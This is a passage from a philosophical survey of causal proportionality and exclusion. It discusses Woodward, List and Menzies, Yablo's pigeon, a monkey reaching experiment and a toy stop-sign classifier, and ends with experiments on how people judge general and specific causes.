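Without clause (b), excess detail is no longer a defect in itself. A variable with a value for every shade satisfies (P*) as well as RED does, if it comes with a rule stating which shades make Sophie peck. Hitchcock makes the same point in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* with a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. An explanation can give the exact weight, W = 32, and add a function g that equals 1 (the picture falls) for weights above 20 pounds and 0 otherwise. The weight describes what happened, and the function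 describes how falling depends on weight. In Yablo's examples, a single description of the cause has to convey both, which is why exact descriptions look too specific.

Hitchcock prefers the exact weight to a variable for whether the picture weighs more than 20 pounds, because the exact weight also helps determine the shipping cost and whether someone can lift the picture, while the yes-or-no variable is useful only for this hook. In reply, Woodward agrees that several effects together can call for a finer variable than one of them would. This is also a reason to keep the exact octagon sum in the classifier, since it accounts for both the label and the confidence. Blanchard is less willing to give up clause (b), and is not entirely convinced that Sober and Shapiro's example shows that RED is no better than the full list of shades.

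### Red target, tickle or brain stimulation

Franklin-Hall argues that the obvious fix for the cyan case, requiring the cause variable to cover all the relevant possibilities, goes too far in the other direction. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum electrically. Let V* be true if there is a red target, a tickle or brain stimulation, and false otherwise. V* covers more of the ways to bring about pecking than RED does, so by this requirement it should be the better explanatory variable. But an explanation that cites V* specifies almost nothing about what happened, and Franklin-Hall says it induces "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

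The same problem arises outside the pigeon example. An ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. If covering more possibilities always improved an explanation, the ecologist should instead cite a single variable that is true if there were many foxes, a flood, hunters, an outbreak of rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

Woodward replies by distinguishing variables from their values. A variable can have only one value at a time for a given object. For example, a cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms. If two variables are fully distinct, every combination of their values is logically possible. Scarlet and crimson exclude each other, so they are values of the same variable, while a red target and a tickle can occur together or separately, so they belong to different variables.

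In a causal graph, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, Woodward would therefore draw separate arrows to PECK from RED, TICKLE and STIMULATION. A blindfold removes the arrow from RED but not the other two. A graph with only one arrow, from V* to PECK, cannot represent this change. The separate arrows also let us infer causes from effects. For example, if Sophie pecks when there is no red target, a tickle becomes more likely. By (P*), the graph with three causes is better because it represents dependence that the graph with V* leaves out.

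RED alone still omits the effect of tickling. Woodward classifies this as a missing arrow and reserves "failure of proportionality" for badly chosen variables. He admits the division is somewhat arbitrary, because both defects are omissions.

The table compares the five variables. The entries under (P*) assume that the explanandum is whether Sophie pecks.

| Cause variable | (M*) | (M**) | (P) | (P*) |
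|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or not red | Meets it | Meets it | Meets both clauses | Fully represents dependence on colour |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | Meets it | Fails | Fails clause (a) | Omits the other shades of red |
| Scarlet or cyan | Meets it | Meets it | Meets both clauses | Omits all other colours |
| Every shade, with a rule for pecking | Meets it | Meets it | Fails clause (b) | Does as well as red or not red |
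| V* | Meets it | Meets it | Meets both clauses | Omits the separate routes to pecking |

Woodward's distinction also handles the disjunction that Yablo's looser test allowed for the classifier, "either the sum exceeds 2 or someone has overwritten the output with 'stop sign'". The two parts of the disjunction involve separate variables, because a researcher can overwrite the output whatever the sum is.

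The octagon feature seems to have the same defect. A researcher can set units 12 and 40 independently, so they are distinct variables too, and their sum lumps them together. Cutting the connection from unit 12 to the next layer would be like blindfolding Sophie. The label depends on the two units only through their sum, but this doesn't set the feature apart, because Sophie's pecking also depends on the three stimuli only through whether at least one is present.

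The better defence of the feature is that both units enter a single calculation in the next layer, whereas sight and touch reach Sophie's brain by different routes. This defence requires a way to count routes. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* similarly argues that Woodward's reply needs precise criteria for telling interventions and pathways apart.

### Conditional irrelevance

(P*) gives no reason to prefer RED to a complete list of shades. Woodward explains why RED is nevertheless sufficient with the idea of conditional irrelevance. A detailed variable Y is irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on a coarser variable X, if three things are true:

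1. Some interventions on X change E.
2. Some interventions on Y change E.
3. If X is held at any one of its values, no intervention on Y that is consistent with that value changes E.

The exact shade of the target is irrelevant to pecking in this sense, conditional on RED. Changing the shade from scarlet to blue can affect whether Sophie pecks. But once we fix whether the target is red, the remaining changes of shade, such as scarlet to crimson or blue to green, make no difference. RED therefore accounts for all of the shade's influence on pecking.

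Woodward presents this as a generalization of Yablo's screening off to every value of both variables. List and Menzies's notion of a realization-insensitive causal relation is closely related, but Woodward does not share their view that a true higher-level causal claim can make the lower-level claim false.

Conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability, which allows different realizers to have different effects. Being coloured is multiply realizable, because a scarlet target and a blue one are both coloured. But if we hold fixed that the target is coloured, its shade still matters, since Sophie pecks at the scarlet target and not the blue one. So even if many brain states can realize the same belief, it does not follow that a psychologist can ignore the brain.

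When conditional irrelevance holds, an explanation can use the coarser variable but doesn't have to. It is not a mistake to explain Sophie's peck by the exact shade together with the rule for pecking, but citing only red leaves out nothing about the colour that pecking depends on. Woodward calls an upper-level explanation autonomous in this sense, which does not imply that it is better than a lower-level one.

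Woodward's scientific example is a gas, whose pressure physicists can explain from a few quantities such as temperature and volume, without listing the position and momentum of every molecule. Once those quantities are fixed, the molecular details are almost irrelevant, though a few very unusual arrangements of molecules would make the gas behave differently. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions of the third requirement, in which the details make no difference for almost all of their values, or for all values within a large range that includes the likely ones.

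Whether even this weaker relation holds is an empirical question. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that if it didn't hold, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer, a possibility they call "model chaos". Woodward expects many psychological explanations to be only partly autonomous, because facts about neurons probably still matter once the psychological variables are fixed. In that case, an explanation that includes both neural and psychological variables is better than a purely psychological one.

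David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo note in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that Woodward's criterion allows redundant detail but counts against lossy compression, in which a simpler variable gives up some information about the effect. A model that leaves out a weak influence has a defect under (P*), however convenient it is. Woodward answers that the drawbacks of including a factor can outweigh the benefits, and that the small or rare effects of some factors are a fact about the world, not just about us.

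### Whether the coarser explanation is better

Franklin-Hall's remaining objection is that interventionists accept any variable with at least two values, so for each new standard they propose, someone can construct a strange variable that meets it. She considers adding stability as a standard, meaning the extent to which a causal relation survives changes in background conditions. Stability initially favours RED over V*. Red targets cause pecking only if there is enough light and Sophie's visual system is intact, while the relation between V* and pecking also depends on the conditions under which tickling and brain stimulation work.

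But we can build those conditions into the variable. Its cause value could be "a red target with enough light and an intact visual system, or a tickle with intact nerves in the skin", and so on for every possible cause. This variable meets (P), covers every possibility and is about as stable as a variable can be, yet no scientist would use it. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on variables. The limit might require variables to correspond to natural properties, or it might depend on human interests, such as which variables we can manipulate.

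Woodward can treat this variable as he treats V*, since the lighting and the colour of the target can vary independently. Franklin-Hall anticipated a version of this reply. She argues that once an explanation can contain a network of separate causes, a network that cites scarlet can cover as many possibilities as one that cites red. A still more detailed network, which describes the mechanism inside the pigeon, will let us answer even more questions about what would have happened otherwise. Separating the variables rules out the disjunction, but proportionality then no longer shows, as it was supposed to, that red is a better explanation than anything more detailed.

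Woodward largely accepts this consequence. He claims only that the coarser explanation is no worse when conditional irrelevance holds, and he denies that a theory of explanation has to show more. He also restricts (P*) to explanations that someone can actually produce. For him, a derivation that exists only in principle doesn't count as one, so fundamental physics usually offers no competing explanation. In the mid-1950s, for example, Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons. The behaviour of superconductors may have followed from that theory in principle, but nobody had yet shown how it depended on anything.

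This restriction gives much less protection in a neural network. Researchers with access to the weights can calculate the output for any activation vector, so the detailed alternative is available. Woodward even allows that a derivation can count as displayed when no human could follow it. Against that alternative, the case for the octagon feature has to rest on conditional irrelevance, which shows that the feature is good enough but not that it is better.

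Blanchard tries to recover the stronger conclusion, at least against overly general explanations. He starts from the idea that explaining an event means identifying interventions that would have changed it. If Sophie pecked at a scarlet target when nobody was tickling or stimulating her, making the target blue would have been enough to prevent the peck. RED conveys this, whereas V* implies only that removing all three stimuli would have prevented the peck.

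Covering more possibilities is a clear improvement only when the added possibilities exclude the ones already covered. RED adds other colours to scarlet and cyan and preserves the information that changing scarlet to cyan would have stopped the pecking. V* adds tickling, which is compatible with any colour, and so loses information. Blanchard therefore revises the exhaustivity requirement so that it favours RED over the scarlet-or-cyan variable but does not rank V* above RED.

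Blanchard adds a principle called Specificity to rank RED above V*. It applies when a broad variable is true whenever at least one of several narrower ones is true. If changing one of the narrower variables would have changed the outcome, and changing any of the others would not, the explanation should cite that one. Citing V* misleadingly suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck. In another example, a rock thrown at 3.8 metres per second breaks a window that any speed above 3 would have broken. "Faster than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than the exact speed, but adding "or a bomb exploded nearby" makes it worse.

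A variation on the Königsberg bridge problem tests the principle. Four islands are joined by bridges, and a walk that crosses each bridge once and returns to its start is impossible if any island has an odd number of bridges. Suppose two of the islands have an odd number. The fact that at least one island does seems a good explanation of why the walk is impossible, although it is a disjunction about all four. Blanchard answers that this fact suffices for the general question of which bridge systems allow such a walk, but that a full explanation for this system should also identify the odd islands. He concedes that the disjunction is still an indispensable part of that explanation.

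Specificity might also count ordinary causes as too general. "The pigeon saw something red" is true whether it saw a red tile or a red shirt, but if it saw the tile, changing the shirt would have made no difference. Blanchard replies that the explanation is about the particular object the pigeon saw. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* still raises the concern that, without some more metaphysical ingredient, the criterion will treat many ordinary causes as disjunctive.

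### What this requires of a network variable

Researchers can test for conditional irrelevance in one layer of a network. When they hold the variable fixed, no other change to the layer must alter the aspect of the output they want to explain. This requirement applies to every value of the variable, not only the value it had on a particular input.

In the stop-sign classifier, the octagon sum meets this requirement for both the label and the confidence. If the sum stays at 5, a researcher can divide it differently between units 12 and 40 and change the other 510 activations in any way without affecting the label or the confidence. The yes-or-no summary meets the requirement only for the label, because the confidence still varies with the sum.

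Unit 40 shows why testing a unit at one value is not enough. Its actual activation of 4 contributes 3.2 to the sum. If activations cannot be negative, no other change to the layer can then remove the label, so the unit seems to pass. But it fails when the researcher holds it at 1, where it contributes only 0.8. The classifier then outputs "stop sign" when unit 12 has activation 3, because the sum is 2.6, but not when unit 12 is at 0.

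The exact vector passes trivially, because nothing else in the layer can change once it is fixed. A counterpart of V* that recorded only whether some combination of activations sufficient for the label was present would also pass. The requirement rules out variables that omit something the output depends on, but a variable that passes may still contain needless detail or lump separate causes together.

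Real networks are likely to meet the requirement only approximately. Suppose unit 7 also had a small influence on the label, with a weight of 0.01 and activations between 0 and 10. It could add at most 0.1 to the total, so it would affect the label only for photographs in which the octagon sum was between 1.9 and 2. The octagon feature would still be very nearly sufficient for the label, but unit 7 would matter to the exact confidence on every photograph.

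## List and Menzies's criterion and the monkey reaching for a target

Woodward's requirement covers every value of a variable and almost every way of realizing it. List and Menzies proposed a criterion that is easier to meet because it considers only circumstances similar to the actual ones. It also has a stronger consequence, that a description with too much detail does not name a cause at all. Their main example comes from research on devices that paralysed people could operate with brain signals.

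### Decoding where a monkey intends to reach

Richard Andersen's group at Caltech implanted electrodes in the brains of three monkeys, mainly in the parietal reach region, an area specialized for reaching movements. *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics* (Musallam 2004) describes the task. A target flashed on a screen, and the monkey had to wait 1.2 to 1.8 seconds before reaching to where it had been. The group recorded 20 or 30 reaches in each direction to find out how the neurons fired before each one.

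In later trials, a computer predicted the target from 900 milliseconds of neural activity during the wait. If the prediction was correct, a cursor appeared at the target and the monkey got its reward without reaching. Any hand movement during the wait ended the trial, so the computer was decoding a plan rather than a movement in progress.

In sessions with one monkey, eight neurons from the parietal reach region were enough to identify the target on 64.4% of trials with four targets and 63.6% of trials with six. With eight targets, sixteen neurons from the dorsal premotor cortex, further along the same pathway, were enough to identify the target on 67.5% of trials, compared with 12.5% by guessing. List and Menzies attribute the 67.5% to the parietal reach region, but their argument doesn't depend on which area the figure came from.

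*Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (Woodward 2008) introduced the experiment into the debate about mental causation. Suppose a monkey forms an intention, I₁, to reach for a target and then makes the reach, A₁. The intention corresponds to a distinctive overall firing rate in a group of neurons, but many different sequences of individual firings produce the same rate. Call these sequences N₁₁, N₁₂, N₁₃ and so on, and suppose that N₁₁ realizes the intention on this occasion. Did the intention cause the reach, or did N₁₁?

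The philosophical version of the case simplifies the experiment. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, acknowledges that it is an idealization to suppose the monkey reaches when and only when its neurons have the right overall rate. In the experiment, the computer was wrong on about a third of trials. The group also recorded the neurons without altering their firing, so the results can't show that a different pattern with the same rate would have led to the same reach.

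### Two counterfactuals

By Kim's exclusion principle, the intention cannot be the cause, because N₁₁ was already sufficient for the reach. List and Menzies answer that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without it either. A cause, they argue, has to make a difference:

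The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if

- (i) if F were present, G would be present; and
- (ii) if F were absent, G would be absent.

Condition (i) rules out causes that are too general, and condition (ii) rules out causes that are too specific. If a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, "more than 50 mg" fails (i) and "exactly 150 mg" fails (ii).

The intention meets both conditions, since the monkey makes this reach if it has the intention and doesn't otherwise. N₁₁ meets (i) but seems to fail (ii). If the neurons had not fired in exactly that pattern, they would presumably have fired in a slightly different one, such as N₁₂, and the monkey would have reached anyway. So the intention caused the reach and N₁₁ did not.

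This is the verdict Yablo wanted, but List and Menzies's criterion reaches it without requiring mental properties to be determinables of physical ones. Anything scarlet must be red in every possible world, whereas many physicalists make only the weaker claim that a neural state guarantees a mental state in worlds physically like ours. The criterion works with either kind of guarantee, so objections about whether pain is related to brain states as red is to scarlet don't apply to it.

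Kim said that his principle concerned a stronger kind of causation, in which a cause produces or generates its effect. List and Menzies reply that he borrows this notion from Elizabeth Anscombe, who treats it as primitive, and that neither Kim nor Anscombe explains it. If it means only that the cause reliably suffices for the effect, the contraceptive pill would count as a cause. Kim therefore still has to explain what production is, though this objection does not prove that there is no such thing.

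### Spheres of similar worlds

To decide when such counterfactuals are true, List and Menzies adapt David Lewis's theory of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The actual world is at the centre of nested spheres. The smallest sphere contains the worlds most similar to it, and larger spheres add less similar ones. The closest P-worlds are the worlds where P is true in the smallest sphere that contains any such world. The counterfactual "if P were true, Q would be true" is true if Q holds in all of them.

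Lewis puts only the actual world in the smallest sphere, because no other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself. That would make condition (i) useless. For example, the monkey has the very general property of intending to reach for some target or other, and it makes reach A₁. The closest world with that property is therefore the actual one, and (i) is automatically true. For (i) to rule out this property, the smallest sphere must also contain a world in which the monkey intends to reach for a different target and makes a different reach.

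List and Menzies therefore let several worlds tie for most similar to ours. They point out that even Lewis ignores some differences between worlds when he judges similarity, and they argue that worlds differing from ours only in those respects belong in the smallest sphere.

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, doubts that ordinary counterfactuals work this way. Suppose Anna bets Beth that if she flicked a switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the cable was brittle and the light might easily have stayed off. The actual outcome settles the bet, as Lewis's version predicts.

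List and Menzies could reply that we expect more of causal claims than of bets. They discuss Lewis's example of a letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. A rejected candidate then takes a job in a distant city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Without the letter those people would never have lived or died, but we hesitate to say that the letter caused their deaths. Woodward attributes this hesitation to the many small changes that would have broken the chain. The example is a good reason to look beyond the actual world when judging causes, but it doesn't determine how far to look.

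### When the intention and the firing pattern are both causes

With causation defined as difference-making, the exclusion principle becomes the claim that a property and its realizer never both make a difference to the same effect. List and Menzies prove exactly when this is false. Let M be a higher-level property such as the intention, N its actual realizer and B the effect. Their compatibility result is that M and N both make a difference to B if and only if

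1. B is present in all the closest M-worlds;
2. B is absent in all the closest worlds without M; and
3. B is absent in all the closest worlds that lack N but still have M.

Conditions 1 and 2 together mean that M makes a difference to B. If they hold, N automatically meets (i). Both M and N are present in the actual world, so the closest M-worlds and the closest N-worlds all lie in the smallest sphere. Every N-world is also an M-world, so the closest N-worlds are among the closest M-worlds.

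For N to meet (ii), B must be absent from all the closest worlds without N. Any of these worlds that also lack M are among the closest worlds without M, so condition 2 ensures that B is absent from them. The others have M through a different realizer, and condition 3 ensures that B is absent from those too.

List and Menzies call the causal relation between M and B realization-sensitive if condition 3 holds. They call it realization-insensitive if B is present in at least one of the closest worlds that have M without N, so that the effect can survive a small change of realizer. When M makes a difference to B and the relation is realization-insensitive, N is not a cause. This is downward exclusion, and the monkey's reach is an example:

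1. In every world in the smallest sphere where the monkey has intention I₁, it makes reach A₁, so I₁ meets (i).
2. In the closest worlds without I₁, the monkey reaches somewhere else or not at all, so I₁ meets (ii).
3. In at least one of the closest worlds without N₁₁, the pattern N₁₂ realizes I₁ and the monkey still makes reach A₁.
4. N₁₁ therefore fails (ii), and only the intention is a cause.

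In upward exclusion, the realizer is a cause and the higher-level property is not. Suppose the effect is a more specific movement, such as a reach with a slight turn of the wrist, and the monkey makes it when and only when its neurons fire in pattern N₁₁.

1. The monkey turns its wrist in every world with N₁₁, so N₁₁ meets (i).
2. It does not turn its wrist in any world without N₁₁, so N₁₁ meets (ii).
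3. The smallest sphere contains a world in which N₁₂ realizes I₁. There the monkey has the same intention but doesn't turn its wrist.
4. I₁ therefore fails (i), and only N₁₁ is a cause.

Both derivations depend on where the worlds with N₁₂ are. The table shows what happens when they move.

| Effect | Worlds where N₁₂ realizes the intention | What causes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reach A₁ | Among the closest worlds without N₁₁ | Only the intention |
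| Reach A₁ | Further away, as are all other realizers of the intention | Both |
| Reach with a turn of the wrist | In the smallest sphere | Only N₁₁ |
| Reach with a turn of the wrist | Outside the smallest sphere, as are all other realizers of the intention | Both |

The same property can stand in both kinds of relation. In Weslake's example, a person's intention to dial a phone number makes them dial and also makes their hand tremble. If a slightly different neural pattern had realized the intention, the person would still have dialled, but their hand would not have trembled. The intention causes both effects, but it excludes its realizer only as a cause of the dialling.

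List and Menzies expect most causal relations in psychology and the other special sciences to be realization-insensitive, because scientists usually look for relations that hold however the higher-level property is realized. If so, the exclusion principle is true in those cases, but it rules out the neural property as the cause instead of the mental one. Whether a particular relation is realization-insensitive is an empirical question, so no general argument can settle it.

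### Crimson and blue disks in a box

Jäger describes a case where downward exclusion fails although nothing about Sophie has changed. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson one, and Sophie pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets (ii) and counts as a cause alongside red, although the disk's exact shade matters as little as before. None of the closest worlds without crimson contains a red disk, so condition 3 of the compatibility result holds trivially.

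Yablo's own test avoids this problem because it depends on what Sophie would have done if the disk had been red but not crimson, however unlikely that was. Jäger builds a similar requirement into his alternative. For crimson to be a cause, Sophie must not peck if any more general property, such as red, is present without crimson. He has to exclude artificial disjunctions, such as "red or with a worm attached", from these general properties.

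Weslake notes that the original story doesn't include how the target came to be crimson. List and Menzies say it is natural to assume that the target would otherwise have been another shade of red, but nothing in the story supports this. Weslake adds that our judgement stays the same whether we stipulate that this is true or that it is false. If that is right, the judgement can't depend on this counterfactual.

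List and Menzies allow similarity to depend on context, so they could say that merely comparing red with crimson brings the other shades closer. This would give the right answer about the box, but only by choosing the similarity relation to fit the answer.

Woodward's conditional irrelevance doesn't require an assumption about what would have replaced the actual realizer, because it covers every pattern that realizes the same intention. Suppose some rare pattern, N₁₉, also realizes I₁ but makes the monkey miss. Conditional irrelevance then fails, at least in its strict form, but if N₁₉ occurs only in distant worlds, it doesn't affect whether List and Menzies's criterion is met. Their criterion is therefore easier to satisfy, but satisfying it doesn't show that unusual realizers would have the same effect.

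Jäger also objects that the criterion depends on the size of the smallest sphere, which List and Menzies never specify. His example comes from Menzies and List's *The Causal Autonomy of the Special Sciences* (2010). Someone waves for a taxi, and two candidate causes are the intention to wave for a taxi and the more general intention to wave.

- If the person waves for a taxi in every world in the smallest sphere, both intentions are causes.
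- If the sphere is a little larger, it includes a world in which the person waves at a friend instead, and only the intention to wave for a taxi is a cause.
- If it is larger still, it includes a world in which the person intends to wave for a taxi but suddenly feels too weak, and neither intention is a cause.

Jäger's solution keeps Lewis's smallest sphere and replaces (i) with the requirement that nothing more specific than the cause be needed for the effect. On this account a property and its realizer are never both causes, so the exclusion principle is true after all. But red is then not detailed enough to be the cause of Sophie's peck, because she also had to be able to move, with the target within reach and enough light. Jäger accepts that a cause is then a long conjunction and treats its parts as contributing causes. His account doesn't rely on an unexplained sphere, but it no longer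 gives the short answer that made the pigeon example appealing.

### Whether "N₁₁ caused the reach" is false

List and Menzies hold that a causal claim is true only if the cause is proportional to the effect. On their view "N₁₁ caused the reach" is false, whereas Woodward would call it true but less informative than the claim about the intention.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, trace the disagreement to the fact that Woodward's minimal condition requires only that *some* intervention on the cause would change the effect, while List and Menzies's conditions must hold in *all* the closest worlds. On Woodward's condition, the realizer of a higher-level cause is always a cause too. Any intervention that removes the monkey's intention has to remove N₁₁ along with every other pattern that could realize the intention, and the reach then doesn't happen. So at least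 one intervention on N₁₁ prevents the reach, which is enough to satisfy Woodward's condition.

McDonnell's complaint that strict proportionality makes ordinary causal claims false applies to List and Menzies, but they have a partial answer. If no other poison was available, it is true by their criterion that the hemlock killed Socrates. McDonnell replies that List and Menzies did not ask for such details about Sophie before concluding that the shade of the target was not a cause.

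Pre-emption, in which a backup cause would have produced the same effect, is a harder case for List and Menzies. Suzy throws the only rock and breaks a window, but if she had not thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, but it isn't the cause by List and Menzies's criterion, because the window would have broken without it. "A child's throw" meets both conditions, so that would be the cause instead.

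List and Menzies set pre-emption aside as a complication, but McDonnell points out that other theories handle this case. Lewis traces a chain of dependence from Suzy's throw to the rock's position in mid-air, and from there to the broken window. If List and Menzies did the same, they would have to accept that each step in a chain can be proportional when the whole chain is not. Woodward holds fixed that Billy doesn't throw, which makes the window's breaking depend on Suzy's throw. McDonnell asks why, if we can do that, we shouldn't also hold fixed that the target is no other shade of red when we ask about crimson.

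Woodward's distinction between variables and their values offers a possible answer. Whether Billy throws and whether Suzy throws are separate variables, so we can change one and hold the other fixed. Crimson and scarlet, however, are values of one variable. If we remove crimson and forbid every other shade of red, we also remove red, and the test no longer compares two ways of being red. This answer would let List and Menzies count Suzy's throw as a cause, though they would have to add to their definition a rule about what to hold fixed.

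Weslake argues that the criterion also has trouble with variables that have more than two values. Suppose a plant dies without water, survives with a moderate amount and dies with too much. Nobody watered it, and it died. If every alternative has to make a difference, the lack of water did not kill the plant, because too much water would have killed it as well. The cause would be that the plant got either no water or too much. List and Menzies can reply that in the closest world where someone waters the plant, it gets a moderate amount. But this reply depends on which worlds are closest, and Weslake used the Sophie example to argue that our judgements don't seem to depend on that.

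Downward exclusion also implies that some physical effects have no cause at the level of exact neural states. Weslake thinks we have good evidence that every event with a cause has a physical cause. List and Menzies can still say that every such event has a sufficient physical condition. In the monkey's case, they can add that the overall firing rate is itself a physical property and, in the idealized version, makes a difference to the reach just as the intention does.

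Weslake, like Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, would keep the two counterfactuals but use them to assess explanations. For Weslake, crimson and red both caused Sophie's peck, but we prefer to mention red because that explanation tells us more about when she would peck, applies to more situations and would still hold if the target were scarlet. This accounts for the preference without making so many ordinary claims false. Like Yablo's version, though, it gives up the reply to Kim, so anyone who wants to defend the intention as a cause has to reject the exclusion principle directly.

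### Which activation vectors count as nearby

In a neural network, the exact activation vector corresponds to N₁₁, and a variable such as whether the sum exceeds 2 corresponds to the intention. List and Menzies's criterion requires the output to stay the same under small changes to the vector that preserve the variable's value, and to change in the closest cases where that value changes.

A researcher has to define what counts as a small change to a vector, or list of numbers. List and Menzies assume that there is always a smallest sphere containing a world where the antecedent of a counterfactual is true. With continuous quantities, no vector is the closest to the actual one, because halving any change gives a closer vector. (Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a closest vector does exist, but it may differ only in the last digit of one activation.) The researcher therefore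 has to choose a radius and treat all vectors within it as equally close. This radius is the size of the smallest sphere, and Jäger found that size unexplained.

The choice affects the results for the stop-sign classifier, where units 12 and 40 have activations 3 and 4 and their weighted sum, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, is 5. The distance between two vectors is the usual one, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, a change of length r can raise or lower the weighted sum by at most r. A radius of 2 therefore includes weighted sums from 3 to 7, and a radius of 4 includes those from 1 to 9. Beyond the radius, vectors at a smaller distance count as closer.

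| Candidate cause of the label | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact vector | Fails (ii) | Fails (ii) |
| The sum is 5 | Fails (ii) | Fails (ii) |
| The sum exceeds 2 | Meets both | Meets both |
| The sum exceeds 1 | Meets both | Fails (i) |
| Unit 40 exceeds 0.25 | Meets both | Fails (i) |

The exact vector and "the sum is 5" fail because some nearby vectors have a different sum, such as 4.9, but the same label. "The sum exceeds 1" is too general, but with a radius of 2 the test does not detect this because no vector within that distance has a sum between 1 and 2.

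The condition on unit 40 passes for a similar reason. If only unit 40 changes, the label disappears when its activation falls to 0.25, because the sum is then exactly 2. The smaller radius doesn't include vectors in which unit 12 has also fallen enough to remove the label while unit 40 is still above 0.25. Conditional irrelevance would rule out both candidates, because it isn't limited to vectors near the actual one.

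A researcher can sample nearby vectors by adding a little random noise to every activation. This works for the yes-or-no summary, whose value stays the same unless the noise is large, but not for an exact sum, which almost any noise will change. To explain the classifier's confidence, the researcher would have to keep the sum at 5 by making changes that cancel out, such as raising unit 12 by 0.4 and lowering unit 40 by 0.3. Noise may also create combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. In a less tidy network, later layers might respond to these in ways that have little to do with how they process real photographs.

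The other option is to count a vector as nearby if a similar photograph produces it. This avoids artificial combinations, but the result then depends on the collection of photographs. If the collection contains only the stop sign and the tree, the classifier is in the same position as Sophie with the two disks. The only alternative to the actual vector is the tree's, which removes the label, so the exact vector counts as a cause, although it did not when noise was used.

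Comparing photographs can also make an irrelevant activation look like a cause. Suppose unit 200 responds to the word "STOP" but doesn't affect the later layers, and that in this collection the word appears on every octagon and nowhere else. The label is then present exactly when unit 200 is active. List and Menzies exclude such cases by banning backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that if unit 200 had been inactive, the photograph would have contained no octagon. In their test, unit 200 has to change while the activations that don't depend on it stay the same.

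A researcher can combine the two approaches by taking a realistic value from a similar photograph and patching it into one part of the vector at a time. A photograph of a stop sign with its lettering worn away would supply a low activation for unit 200, and patching in that activation would leave the label unchanged. To test whether a realistic change to the octagon sum changes the label, the researcher could patch in the activations of units 12 and 40 from a photograph of the same sign in dimmer light. The researcher still has to decide how dim the light can be before the photograph no longer counts as similar.

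## Experiments on how people judge general and specific causes

Both sides of the exclusion debate appeal to intuition. Kim wrote that his conclusion arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation", and List and Menzies support their view with the intuition that red, not crimson, causes Sophie's peck. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo (2021), in *Experiments on causal exclusion*, tested whether non-philosophers share these intuitions.

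### Lizards that eat yorgis

Online participants in the United States imagined that they were scientists studying a plant called the yorgi on another planet. Lizards that eat yorgis get arteritis, small tears in the lining of their arteries. In one version of the story, all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which stretch and crack the lining. In the other, some yorgis consist of alpha-molecules and others of pointed beta-molecules, which cut the lining. In this second version, being a yorgi is multiply realized, and each realizer causes arteritis in its own way. Some participants read a parallel story about rocks. The researchers avoided mental states because some people may not regard them as physical.

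In the first experiment's scenario, a lizard eats Y38, a yorgi made of alpha-molecules, and gets arteritis. The 68 participants chose whether Y38 caused arteritis because it is a yorgi or because it is made of alpha-molecules. If people reasoned as Kim does, they would favour the molecules more strongly when there are two kinds of yorgi, because only then is being a yorgi distinct from having a particular composition. Instead, most participants chose the molecules when there was only one kind of yorgi, and neither answer was reliably more popular when there were two. Multiple realization therefore made people more likely to choose the more proportional answer, that Y38 caused arteritis because it is a yorgi.

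The second experiment had 322 participants and added a third option, that both answers were true. It also varied the verb, since Kim says his principle concerns causes that produce their effects. The table covers the version with two realizers and includes only participants who agreed that the plant or rock was nothing more than an assemblage of its molecules or particles.

| Wording of the question | Both are causes | Only the realizer | Only the higher-level property |
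|---|---|---|---|
| "Made the difference" | 54.8% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| "Caused" | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| "Physically produced" | 77.4% | 12.9% | 9.7% |

Most people accepted both causes whatever the wording, and describing causation as physical production did not make Kim's view more popular. Multiple realization did increase support for downward exclusion, List and Menzies's view that the higher-level cause rules out its realizer. The odds of choosing it were about eight times as high with two realizers as with one, but it remained a minority view.

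The story does not specify what Y38 would have been made of otherwise, so this is not a clean test of List and Menzies's criterion. The criterion rules out alpha-molecules as a cause only if a beta-yorgi is among the closest alternatives. Someone who assumed that Y38 would otherwise have been a harmless plant could accept both causes and still agree with List and Menzies.

### Causes that are too general or too specific

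One step in Kim's argument is that a higher-level property can cause a higher-level effect only by causing that effect's realizer. To test this step, the third experiment divided arteritis into two kinds as well. Alpha-molecules stretch the lining, and beta-molecules make tiny holes in it. A lizard eats a yorgi made of beta-molecules and gets the holes. The 218 participants judged what caused the arteritis and, separately, what caused the holes. These are the answers of the 65 who read the version with two realizers and accepted that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules:

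| Effect | Both are causes | Only the molecules | Only being a yorgi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arteritis | 39 | 16 | 10 |
| Tiny holes | 19 | 43 | 3 |

Being a yorgi is too general to be a proportional cause of the holes, since other yorgis would have stretched the lining instead. Beta-molecules are too specific to be a proportional cause of the arteritis, since alpha-molecules would have caused it too. Most participants rejected the overly general cause but accepted the overly specific one.

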